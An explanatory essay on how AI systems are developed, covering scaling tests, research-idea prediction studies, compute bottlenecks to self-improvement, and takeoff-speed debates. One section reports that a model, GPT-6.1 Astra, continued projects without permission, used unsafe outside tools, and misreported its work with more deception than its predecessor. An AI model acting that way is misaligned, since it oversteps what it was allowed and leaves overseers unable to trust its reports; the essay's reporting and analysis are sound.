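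For example, suppose two designs have the same reducible loss at some small size, but b is 0.05 for the old design and 0.06 for the new one. With 1,000 times as much computation, the new design is about 4 times as efficient as the old. With a million times as much, it is 16 times as efficient. If the new design had instead started out half as efficient as the old, it would have looked worse in every test that used less than 32 times the initial computation.

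If a team dropped every idea that failed its first small test, it would discard this design, much as the goal-directed search in Lehman and Stanley's maze discarded robots on the right path. The team could avoid this mistake by testing models of several sizes and comparing the slopes, but only if it tuned the models well enough to measure them.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute another factor of 3.7 to a correction in how developers divide computation between a larger model and more training data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI concluded from their scaling laws that model size should grow much faster than data. Two years later another group found that the two should grow at the same rate. By then developers had trained several large models on too little data, having drawn the wrong conclusion from small experiments that had run properly. Researchers have since traced much of the disagreement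 to choices that distort results from small models.

Together, the two changes that depend on scale account for a factor of about 1,300, while all the others in the reconstruction account for only 2.6. These numbers are uncertain because the estimates for 2023 extrapolate far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. A small error in the LSTM's slope would change the factor of 352 considerably. The results are still strong evidence that a small test at a single size can badly understate an improvement.

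*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests a different reason for the pattern. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models. If so, researchers with fixed budgets might have found other methods that suited small models. This possibility matters for whether computing power would limit automated research.

### Changing many things in one large run

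A cautious developer tests one change at a time and adds it to the large model only if it helps. A bolder developer may try a "YOLO run" (from "you only live once"), which is researchers' name for putting many changes into a single large run and hoping they work together. This saves time, and it may be the only way to try ideas whose benefits don't appear in small models.

The risk is that nobody can tell what caused the result. If the model turns out badly, one harmful change may have hidden the benefit of nine good ones. Hekmatpour made the same complaint about Knuth's way of testing TeX, but Knuth could step through his program one statement at a time until he reached a mistake. A developer can't find a bad design choice in a trained model that way. The usual remedy is to remove changes one by one and retrain, which may be too expensive at full size.

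Separate tests don't fully solve the problem either. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from the individual changes between the LSTM and a modern transformer and got a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9. A team that had tested each part on its own would therefore have expected nearly three times the improvement it got. The drive arms in Babbage's engine likewise failed only in the full machine.

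Developers can feasibly test combinations of changes in very small models. Ten changes that a developer can either make or leave out give 1,024 combinations. By Lourie and Cho's arithmetic, trying each combination with 256 settings in models of 4 million parameters would take about as much computation as four training runs with a billion parameters. That would expose many bad combinations, but not those that fail only in larger models.

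A forecast also makes a large run less risky. If the loss rises well above the forecast curve, the developers can stop, return to a saved copy of the model and change something. OpenAI made its forecasts for GPT-4 partly to be more confident in the run. This check is weaker in a YOLO run, because the developers may have no small models with the same combination of changes from which to draw a curve.

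### Close releases and sudden jumps in scores

Developers now release models in quick succession. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, changed 17 times, or about once every seven weeks. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes an even quicker sequence. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, later that month, and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Anyone building the next model could study a slightly weaker one that millions of people were already using.

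Yet some scores rose abruptly over the same period. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent when the puzzles were released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with different supporting software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. So the software around the model accounted for a large part of the range in scores.

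Steady progress can produce jumps like these when a task requires many correct steps in a row. Suppose a puzzle takes 50 moves and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each move right 90 per cent of the time solves 0.5 per cent of such puzzles. At 98 per cent per move it solves 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent it solves 61 per cent. The real puzzles are more complicated, so this may not explain what happened on ARC-AGI-3. But the example shows that a sudden rise in a score is weak evidence of a major change in design.

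The jumps matter more to people who use test scores as a warning. Developers had many weaker systems to study before September, but in March their scores on this test barely differed. A working intermediate system is useful to its designers only if they measure something that changes before the ability appears.

### What testing found in GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults that a forecast of its loss would not have revealed. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company's safety staff found that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

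The same version was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, which is giving up when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its instructions. The two may well be connected, since an agent that tries to get around every obstacle may also try to get around a missing permission.

OpenAI could tell that the fault was a step backwards because it had an earlier system for comparison. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the new model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. Without a predecessor, OpenAI would have known that the model sometimes misreported its work, but not that something in the latest changes had probably made this worse.

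Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI will look for the cause while it keeps refining the model. The company evidently hopes to repair the model without starting again, but it hasn't said how much the model will have to change.

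## Automated AI research: whether ideas can be judged without running them

If developers could tell in advance which changes would improve a large model, they could make them all at once and skip most of their small training runs. An AI with that foresight might manage the design leap that Fox doubted anyone could make. Coding agents already repair familiar programs almost as well by reading them as by running them. Research ideas are harder to judge because nobody has a finished program or a list of correct answers to check them against. In the past two years, researchers have begun to measure how well people and language models can judge such ideas.

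### Picking the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers. Both ideas in a pair have the same goal, such as tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules, and the paper they come from compares them on at least three benchmarks. A forecaster reads descriptions of both ideas without the results and predicts which one won on more benchmarks.

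The test set had 1,585 pairs of ideas. In each, at least one idea appeared after 1 June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The team trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 other pairs and gave it summaries of related papers from before that date. The model then picked the winner in 77 per cent of the test pairs.

Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 got 52 per cent right, and Wen and colleagues concluded that such models do no better than random guessing. This seems to understate the models' ability slightly. Each model had to judge every pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and the team marked the pair as wrong if the two answers disagreed. Tossing a coin for every answer would score only 25 per cent on average, so 52 per cent is probably better than guessing.

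Papers usually report that their own method beat the older ones, so a model might have done well just by guessing which idea was new. But the team found that the trained model was about as accurate when the older idea had won. Attaching the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also made little difference.

To compare the trained model with people, the team recruited 25 language-processing researchers and gave them 45 pairs on five topics. Five researchers judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, and the trained model was right on 29. Using only the best researcher on each topic, picked after the fact, would have raised the human score to just 27. But 45 pairs is a small sample, and the model's true accuracy on pairs like these could be anywhere from about 50 to 78 per cent. Nine minutes is also very little time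 for a decision that a researcher might otherwise think over for weeks. The experiment is therefore better evidence that experts judge ideas poorly when they decide quickly than that they can't judge ideas at all.

The team's last test used 33 pairs, each matching an unpublished idea against a standard method. The model got 21 right, or 64 per cent. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

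The trained model also gives no reasons for its answers. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy fell back to 48 per cent. Babbage could explain why his carry mechanism ought to work, and other people could check his explanation. A designer who relies on this model gets a fairly accurate answer but has no explanation to check.

### What a fairly good tip is worth

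Being right 77 per cent of the time isn't enough to make many design choices in a row without testing. Suppose a design depends on ten choices, each between two options, and the designer always follows the model's advice. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten choices are right is about 7 per cent. Some of the wrong choices may do no harm, but the designer can't tell which.

The model would be more useful for deciding what to test first. Suppose 10 of a laboratory's 100 ideas would work, and a predictor lets through 70 per cent of the good ideas and 30 per cent of the bad ones. (These rates roughly correspond to 77 per cent accuracy on pairs, if the predictor's scores for good and bad ideas follow bell curves of the same width.) The laboratory then runs 34 experiments and finds 7 of the 10 good ideas. It needs about five experiments for each success instead of ten, which is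 a big reduction, but it still runs dozens of experiments.

Nobody seems to have shown such a saving in practice. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on results from public leaderboards match or beat the leading large models at comparing ideas. It proposes using them to shortlist ideas, but includes too few experiments to show how much this would help. It also covers only language processing.

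### Ratings before and after the work

Published ideas have already passed one filter, since somebody thought them worth trying and writing up. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) studied ideas that hadn't passed this filter. In an earlier experiment, reviewers had rated ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet above ideas from human experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out a sample of these ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the system. They assigned the ideas at random within topics the researchers had chosen, without saying who had written them. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and wrote a short paper about it. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know who had written the ideas, rated the results on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives the average ratings.

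| Rating | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

On all four ratings, scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the people's. The final scores for the model's ideas were also lower, but with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance.

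The researchers could change the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They made about three changes per idea, such as using a newer model or replacing a dataset that didn't exist. For six of the model's ideas, they replaced the proposed human ratings of outputs with automatic ones to save time and money. This made those projects less exciting, but the drop was just as large when Si and colleagues excluded them.

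Most of the drop seems to come from what the reviewers could see. Before the experiments, they often assumed the method would work. One wrote that the paper would be worth accepting if the experiments succeeded and might not exist if they failed. Afterwards they had the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs, which they had hardly mentioned before.

Reviewers correctly predicted the average effectiveness of the people's ideas, which stayed at 4.8, but they could hardly tell which individual ideas would work, even though they were specialists reading detailed proposals in their own field. Across individual ideas, the correlation between the effectiveness they expected and the effectiveness reviewers later saw was 0.02 for the people's ideas and 0.17 for the model's, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The samples are so small, and reviewers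 differ so much from each other, that the study could have missed a moderate correlation.

Wen's 33 unpublished ideas appear to come from an early batch of the same projects. The trained model may therefore have done better than the reviewers at much the same job, though nobody has compared them directly. All the ideas were new ways of prompting a language model (wording and arranging its instructions). The results of ideas about training a model may be easier or harder to predict.

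### Letting the experiments choose

The other approach is to make experiments so easy to run that nobody has to predict their results. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes ideas, turns them into code and gets back the results. In each later round, the model sees earlier ideas with their scores, combines some of the successful ones and proposes others unlike anything tried so far.

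The system had to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible and, separately, improve a method for teaching a model mathematics. In ten rounds, the best search cut the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, and another search raised the mathematics score from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent. The best student in a Stanford course with the same mathematics assignment had reached 68.8 per cent. On training time, however, human enthusiasts had cut it to 2.1 minutes by December 2025.

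These searches involved many experiments, since three models each proposed 500 ideas for the mathematics task and 800 for the other, or 3,900 in total. In a comparison of up to 240 ideas, a model that saw the scores of earlier ideas found better ones than the same model without feedback.

The models could produce good ideas, but they needed experiments to find out which ideas were good. Si and colleagues separated ideas that only adjusted settings from ideas that changed the algorithm. On the mathematics task, the algorithmic ideas averaged between 44.5 and 46.5 per cent, depending on the model, while the unchanged method scored 48.0. On the training task, all three models' algorithmic ideas also did worse on average than the unchanged method. Yet most of the best results came from algorithmic ideas.

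The team also tried to train a model to propose better ideas by rewarding it for ones that scored well. The average score of its ideas rose, but the best score didn't, because the model had learned to favor safe ideas. At the start, 51 of the 128 ideas in a round were versions of the same two simple changes, and by the end 119 were. Lehman and Stanley designed novelty search to avoid this kind of narrowing.

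All of this work used small models, and Si and colleagues warn that the best ideas may not help larger ones. A laboratory could not afford anything like 3,900 attempts for ideas that have to be tested at large scale.

### How far labour can replace computing power

That expense could limit self-improvement. Suppose an AI could do the work of any number of researchers while the supply of chips stayed the same. It would have plenty of ideas but no additional computing power to test them.

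The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, σ is the percentage by which a company trying to minimise its costs will increase its computing power per researcher. Either input can replace the other fairly easily when σ is above 1, but the scarcer one limits how much work gets done when σ is below 1.

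Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for this. With equal weights for computing power K and labour L, the effective research effort is

F = (0.5K^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.5L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is 0.5, both of the fractions in the exponents equal −1, so the formula becomes

F = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L)

With K and L both at 1, F is 1. If labour rises to 10 and computing power stays at 1, F is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. More labour can shrink the second term almost to zero, but the first stays at 0.5, so F can never exceed 2. The table shows how strongly F depends on σ.

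| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 |

F measures research effort, which affects how fast the algorithms improve. It doesn't measure how capable the resulting AI is. A laboratory that can at most double its research effort could still reach the same improvements, but it would take at least half as long as before.

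### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, the value in the last row of the table. If this estimate is right, a shortage of chips need not prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms at an ever faster rate. The explosion could still fail to happen if new ideas became too hard to find.

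But researchers at these companies may need experiments close in size to their largest models. Those models grew so quickly that these experiments became more expensive, even though chips got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in their formula, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, and an explosion from better software alone would then be very unlikely.

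The data can't show which version is correct. There were only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess at many wages. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training. Epoch later estimated that experiments and other research used far more computing than final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't matter, because the method uses only changes. But if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong.

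They also describe the results of all their checks as similar, but in one check, which calculates the price of computing power differently, the first estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89. Because this is below 1, labour alone could no longer raise research effort without limit. The limit would be remote in practice, at around 300 times the original effort with equal weights.

### Getting more from each experiment

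More labour can make up for a shortage of computing power if it goes into choosing and designing experiments more carefully. This is Whitfill and Wu's main reason for thinking that σ might be high. In the worked example, halving the number of experiments needed for each success through better selection has the same effect as doubling K. Ten times the labour then gives 3.3 times the effort instead of 1.8, and the upper limit rises from 2 to 4. An AI that could foresee every result would need no experiments, so there would be no upper limit.

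Small experiments have a similar effect. If researchers can learn as much from a model trained with a thousandth of the computation, they can run a thousand experiments with the computation that one would have taken. But Whitfill and Wu note that a constant factor of a thousand doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. It raises the limit only once. To keep raising it, AI researchers would have to predict large runs from smaller and smaller ones. Gundlach's results suggest that this will be difficult, since the improvements that mattered most between 2012 and 2023 were hard to see in small models.

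Sceptics reply that even well-chosen ideas eventually have to pass a large, expensive test. Some economic models don't address this dispute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, acknowledges that the need for computing power to run experiments could hold back progress, but models only whether AI can replace human researchers. Its conditions for an intelligence explosion therefore apply only if experiments aren't the obstacle.

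### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

In September 2026 Tom Cunningham of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a broader calculation with eight co-authors, including Whitfill and Wu. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks whether AI's help with research is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or more computing power. The calculation has three steps:

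1. Algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year, while the effort that goes into research has also roughly tripled. So 1 per cent more effort has gone with about 1 per cent more efficiency.
2. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index.
3. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by at least 1 per cent. One whole point must therefore raise it by about 15 per cent.

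They then roughly estimated the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on programmers' productivity was still in doubt. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is roughly 4.

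The true figure is probably lower. Cunningham and his co-authors think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, and engineers' labour is only one part of research effort. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising, so the latest models could be closer to 15 per cent than the average is. The economists don't rule out that AI will soon reach 15 per cent.

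They consider Whitfill and Wu's estimates inconclusive and suggest better ways to estimate σ. A laboratory could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. To save money, it could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the people, twice the computing power, or both.

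### What the laboratories report

Cunningham and his co-authors quote several figures from AI companies which suggest that AI already does a good deal of the companies' own research. Anthropic compared Claude with its researchers at making research decisions, and reported that Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. This figure is the most relevant to foresight because it concerns judgement about what to do next. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but this is weaker evidence of progress because more code doesn't necessarily mean better models.

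OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. OpenAI also advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers weeks of work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page description of the models' abilities and risks doesn't mention this contribution.

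The companies reported all these figures themselves. They chose what to measure and have an interest in showing that their models are useful. The figures may be accurate, but outsiders can't check them.

### An independent trial

Kirgis and colleagues, most of whom work at universities or the UK's AI Security Institute, ran their own trial. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 the main question of each paper and six days to answer it. The agent had $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credits for computing power, and internet access. Each group of researchers then graded the agent's paper on their question as they would any other submission.

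The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The ideas weren't the main problem, since the agents suggested directions much like those the authors had followed. But the agents abandoned these directions after tests on small, hand-assembled or synthetic datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

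The agents also had time left, and each spent less than half of the $3,000, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the rest. They regularly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the faults the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text, when they needed to design better experiments.

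The trial covered only two papers, and the authors knew that an AI had written what they were grading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the grades were so low that bias probably doesn't explain them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software had much the same result. Kirgis and colleagues plan further trials with newer models, which may well do better.

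### Fewer experiments, or simply more

Agents have done much better when a program can score every attempt. Kirgis and colleagues list several such tasks on which agents beat human experts. In one case, Prime Intellect reported that its agents had used a large automated search over training methods to beat a human baseline for training a small language model quickly. Si and colleagues' search had been far behind on this kind of task. When the score is reliable and each experiment takes little compute, an agent can make up for poor judgement by trying more things, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did with its own code.

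According to the survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026), writing and running code is also the most common way for automated systems to do machine-learning research. So far these systems seem to run more experiments than people do, and run them faster. The agents in Kirgis's trial did cut their experiments short, but that was because they misjudged what the question required.

Better foresight could still explain part of what the companies are seeing. If Claude now makes better research decisions than Anthropic's staff, the company may learn more from each experiment. To find out, someone would have to count how many experiments a laboratory runs for each improvement it keeps, and check whether that number falls as models improve. Cunningham and his co-authors found no public data even on how much laboratories spend on running AI models for research.

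## Byrnes's forecast: a new kind of AI with few useful predecessors

The experiments on automated research all used language models, but a general AI may not be one. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to help make future AI safe, expects general AI to learn by a different method, closer to the brain's. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he forecast that this new kind of AI would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent after perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. The upper figure is close to the 25 person-years that the seL4 team spent on a small kernel and its proof. Byrnes says the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models become superintelligent.

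### Why the last stretch might be short

Byrnes assumes, without defending it, that language models will never carry out very long projects on their own, such as founding a company and building it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue. People can do this, so some algorithm can. He believes this algorithm has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet.

Byrnes's evidence that it exists is the human brain. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. The rather small genome has to contain the design of the whole brain, and that design changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that same brain invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that a single AI design could learn one new job after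 another without engineers adapting it.

Byrnes expects the last stretch to be short mainly because he thinks the core is simple. A simple core could still take a long time to perfect, but he also points to how the AI would learn. Language models imitate human text, which makes them useful quickly but, he thinks, leaves them stuck near the level of the people who wrote it. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled person was hard, but making it far better than anyone then took little extra work. He argues that anything that could keep a brain-like AI from becoming superintelligent would already have kept it from doing intellectual work that language models can't do.

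That is a high bar, and it rises as language models improve. A new method gets little attention or money until it can do something the old one can't, so better language models would make its early versions look even less important.

Once a brain-like AI has passed the bar, many easy improvements remain. Its developers could make it larger and faster, copy it, and merge what the copies have learned. If they got stuck on a detail, they could consult about 100,000 papers on how the brain works. Byrnes couldn't think of any obstacle that would keep an impressive-looking AI below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments.

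He also expects it to need very little computing power, and guesses a thousandth of what developers used to train language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so this would be about 2 × 10^22. He imagines researchers using about ten H100s, a common AI chip, to train the AI to an adult human level in a couple of weeks. Ten H100s at full speed perform about 1.2 × 10^22 operations in two weeks, so his two estimates are roughly consistent.

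Byrnes also guesses that a single gaming chip would be enough, which is harder to believe. One commenter pointed out that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. At one byte per synapse, an AI of the same size would need 100 terabytes of memory, about 3,000 times as much as a top gaming chip has. An AI might need far fewer connections, but nobody knows how many.

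### What the developers would have run

Byrnes does expect researchers to run some systems along the way. They already publish small models of the kind he has in mind. He expects them to keep doing so, and to make the models run efficiently on ordinary chips long before the models can do anything important. An early version might earn money in robotics. His 0 to 30 person-years start only after all this work, which has already taken decades.

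Byrnes says these systems will seem unimportant. He compares them to probabilistic programming, a technique with some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses that most people in AI ignore. He expects at most about two years between this stage and superintelligence, and doesn't rule out getting from one to the other in a single training run. He expects no public release in between, and perhaps no real use inside the company either. Safe Superintelligence could be hiding a strong system from outsiders, but in Byrnes's scenario even the developers would have no strong system to study until almost the end.

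So Byrnes's forecast is compatible with Fox's doubt. A small model that learns to stack blocks is a working system and might lead to a better one, but its developers would learn little from it about a system that can outwit them. Byrnes concludes that researchers should work out safety measures and test procedures while the new method still looks irrelevant.

### Christiano's opposing view

The safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for useful predecessors in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something, so somebody will probably build that first. He also argued that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world, because the economy would grow almost as fast with it as with the better AI, and it would be almost as useful to an army.

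Christiano made a checkable prediction that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes steady growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times today's rate, so people would notice. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

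Christiano's view assumes that people are trying hard. If many companies compete to build something valuable, they will probably have already tried cheaper, weaker versions and sold those that worked. A large jump is more likely in a field that few people have worked on, such as Go. In 2021 Christiano estimated that Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the rating scale that players use, and that AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. That is 16 years' worth of progress in about five. After some adjustments, he put AlphaZero about ten years ahead of schedule. He attributed this to how little anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind did. Low investment would no longer explain such a jump in AI as a whole.

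Two other writers expect gradual development for different reasons. Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that AI would grow as a wide range of services, each developed for particular tasks. Some of these services would help develop more AI, so progress could become very fast without anyone building a single general agent. People would have used and tested the services throughout. Brian Tomasik, a writer on AI and suffering who has worked as a software engineer, thinks of intelligence as a large collection of abilities and techniques that programmers would have to build and fit together, as in other big software projects. If he is right, intelligence has no simple core, and Byrnes's last stretch would be very long.

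### The dispute under Byrnes's post

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most thorough reply under *Foom & Doom 1*. He granted that a new kind of AI might replace language models, but expected its first useful version to be very inefficient. He thought somebody would use a huge cluster of chips to train a system that automated large parts of AI research, and would do so more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

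Byrnes's own estimate of computing power supports this objection. If the finished AI needs a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, developers could have afforded to train a version a thousand times less efficient in 2022, and could afford an even less efficient one today. If inefficiency is the only problem with the early versions, some of them should be impressive well before the design is finished. Byrnes, however, expects researchers to fix the inefficiency early, while they are still working with toy models. The objection would also fail if the early versions lacked an essential part that more computing power couldn't make up for.

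Greenblatt read AlphaZero's history differently too. The related program AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human player to somewhat above the best in about 25 hours of training. But programmers had spent many years getting chess and Go programs through the human range, and some programs that imitated people had come fairly close to the best players. Greenblatt estimated that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times as much computation, if developers chose the best program size for each amount of computation. Byrnes can accept these numbers, since he is counting researchers' time and expects computing power to be plentiful. The long history of chess programs is harder for him to explain away, though he could say that most of them used the wrong method.

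They also disagreed about whether developers could combine the new method with imitation. Greenblatt thought they would, because it would give them something useful sooner. Byrnes replied that when Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she says "huh?", and a device in her brain that made her repeat Bob's words would only get in her way. Greenblatt answered that people do learn from each other's behaviour, and that developers only need to find some way to use such data, whether or not the brain's own algorithm can. I think Greenblatt's argument is stronger, because Byrnes showed only that one crude kind of imitation would be a hindrance, and engineers with a large financial incentive would try many others.

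Another commenter argued that because natural selection makes small changes and keeps the ones that help, each part of the brain's algorithm should have been useful when it first appeared. If there are, say, 20 such parts, a few might produce an impressive AI, and the rest might take a long time to find. Byrnes replied that an AI with only some of the parts would do only what language models can already do. A third commenter suggested that although the modern steam engine developed from simpler working engines, someone who copied it piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place.

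Avida's first EQU program was similarly fragile, although simpler functions had led up to it. The argument from evolution therefore implies only that a partial brain was useful to the animal that had it. A rat's brain is excellent for a rat, but a company that built an AI with a rat's abilities might find few customers. Christiano's argument depends on predecessors that people would pay for or be alarmed by, and the argument from evolution doesn't show that there would be any.

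Some readers doubted that the core algorithm of intelligence is in the cortex. One, who had worked on models of a deeper part of the brain, thought the cortex does roughly what language models do, so a general AI would be a language model with some additions. Another noticed that Byrnes inferred a core algorithm simpler than language models from a brain that looks far messier than they do. Byrnes generally answers that much of the mess is irrelevant. For example, nobody needs to copy the brain circuits that control which muscles contract when a person vomits. But he can't yet say which parts are relevant, so his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is an intuition about an algorithm that nobody has seen. One commenter complained that the post's boldest claims rested only on intuition.

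Greenblatt's estimates are far from Byrnes's forecast. He gave about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s, or the equivalent, would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in less than two weeks, before any larger group had built a powerful AI. But he gave about a 10 per cent chance that, before AI could fully automate AI research, there would be a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress, and he thought people working on safety paid too little attention to this possibility.

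### The first reactor

Yudkowsky had answered Christiano in 2021 with examples from history. He thought that after any sudden advance, people could find some earlier system and call it a slightly worse version. He said that an hour before the first nuclear reactor ran, there had been one that almost ran. The physicists had built other nuclear systems, but none produced useful power.

In a reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out unless something keeps supplying neutrons. In that case each neutron from the source leads on average to a total of

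1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons, which is 10 if *k* is 0.9, 100 if it is 0.99, and 1,000 if it is 0.999. At 1.001 the sum has no limit, and the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. Yudkowsky used this to argue that a tiny change in a design can make an enormous difference to what it does.

Enrico Fermi's group could anticipate this. From 1941, the physicists built piles of graphite and uranium that were too small to sustain a reaction. They put a neutron source at the bottom, measured how quickly neutron numbers fell with height, and calculated what *k* would be in a pile so large that no neutrons escaped. The first such pile at Columbia University gave 0.87, so even an infinitely large copy could not have sustained a reaction. A pile built in Chicago with purer materials gave 1.007 in the summer of 1942. The group built sixteen more that autumn to test its supplies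 of graphite and uranium.

A real pile also has to be large enough, because it loses neutrons through its surface. The radius it needs is roughly proportional to 1/√(*k* − 1), where *k* is again the value without these losses. Raising *k* from 1.01 to 1.04 therefore halves the required radius and reduces the volume to an eighth. The physicists could use their small piles to estimate how much material the reactor would need.

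They then built it one layer at a time and measured the neutrons as it grew. The count rose ever more steeply and would have been hard to extrapolate, so they plotted a quantity that fell towards zero as the pile approached the critical size. Fermi used this curve to forecast that the reaction would sustain itself between the 56th and 57th layers. The group finished the 57th on the night of 1 December 1942. The next day, with the last control rod partly withdrawn, *k* for the whole pile, including its losses, reached about 1.0006. The reactor behaved as predicted and produced half a watt.

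Yudkowsky was right that no weaker reactor had ever run. None of the earlier piles did what the reactor was for, so they weren't working intermediate systems by the definition used here. Someone who watched only for useful power would have seen nothing until the last layer. But the physicists had a lot of execution feedback, and they knew almost to the layer when the reactor would start working.

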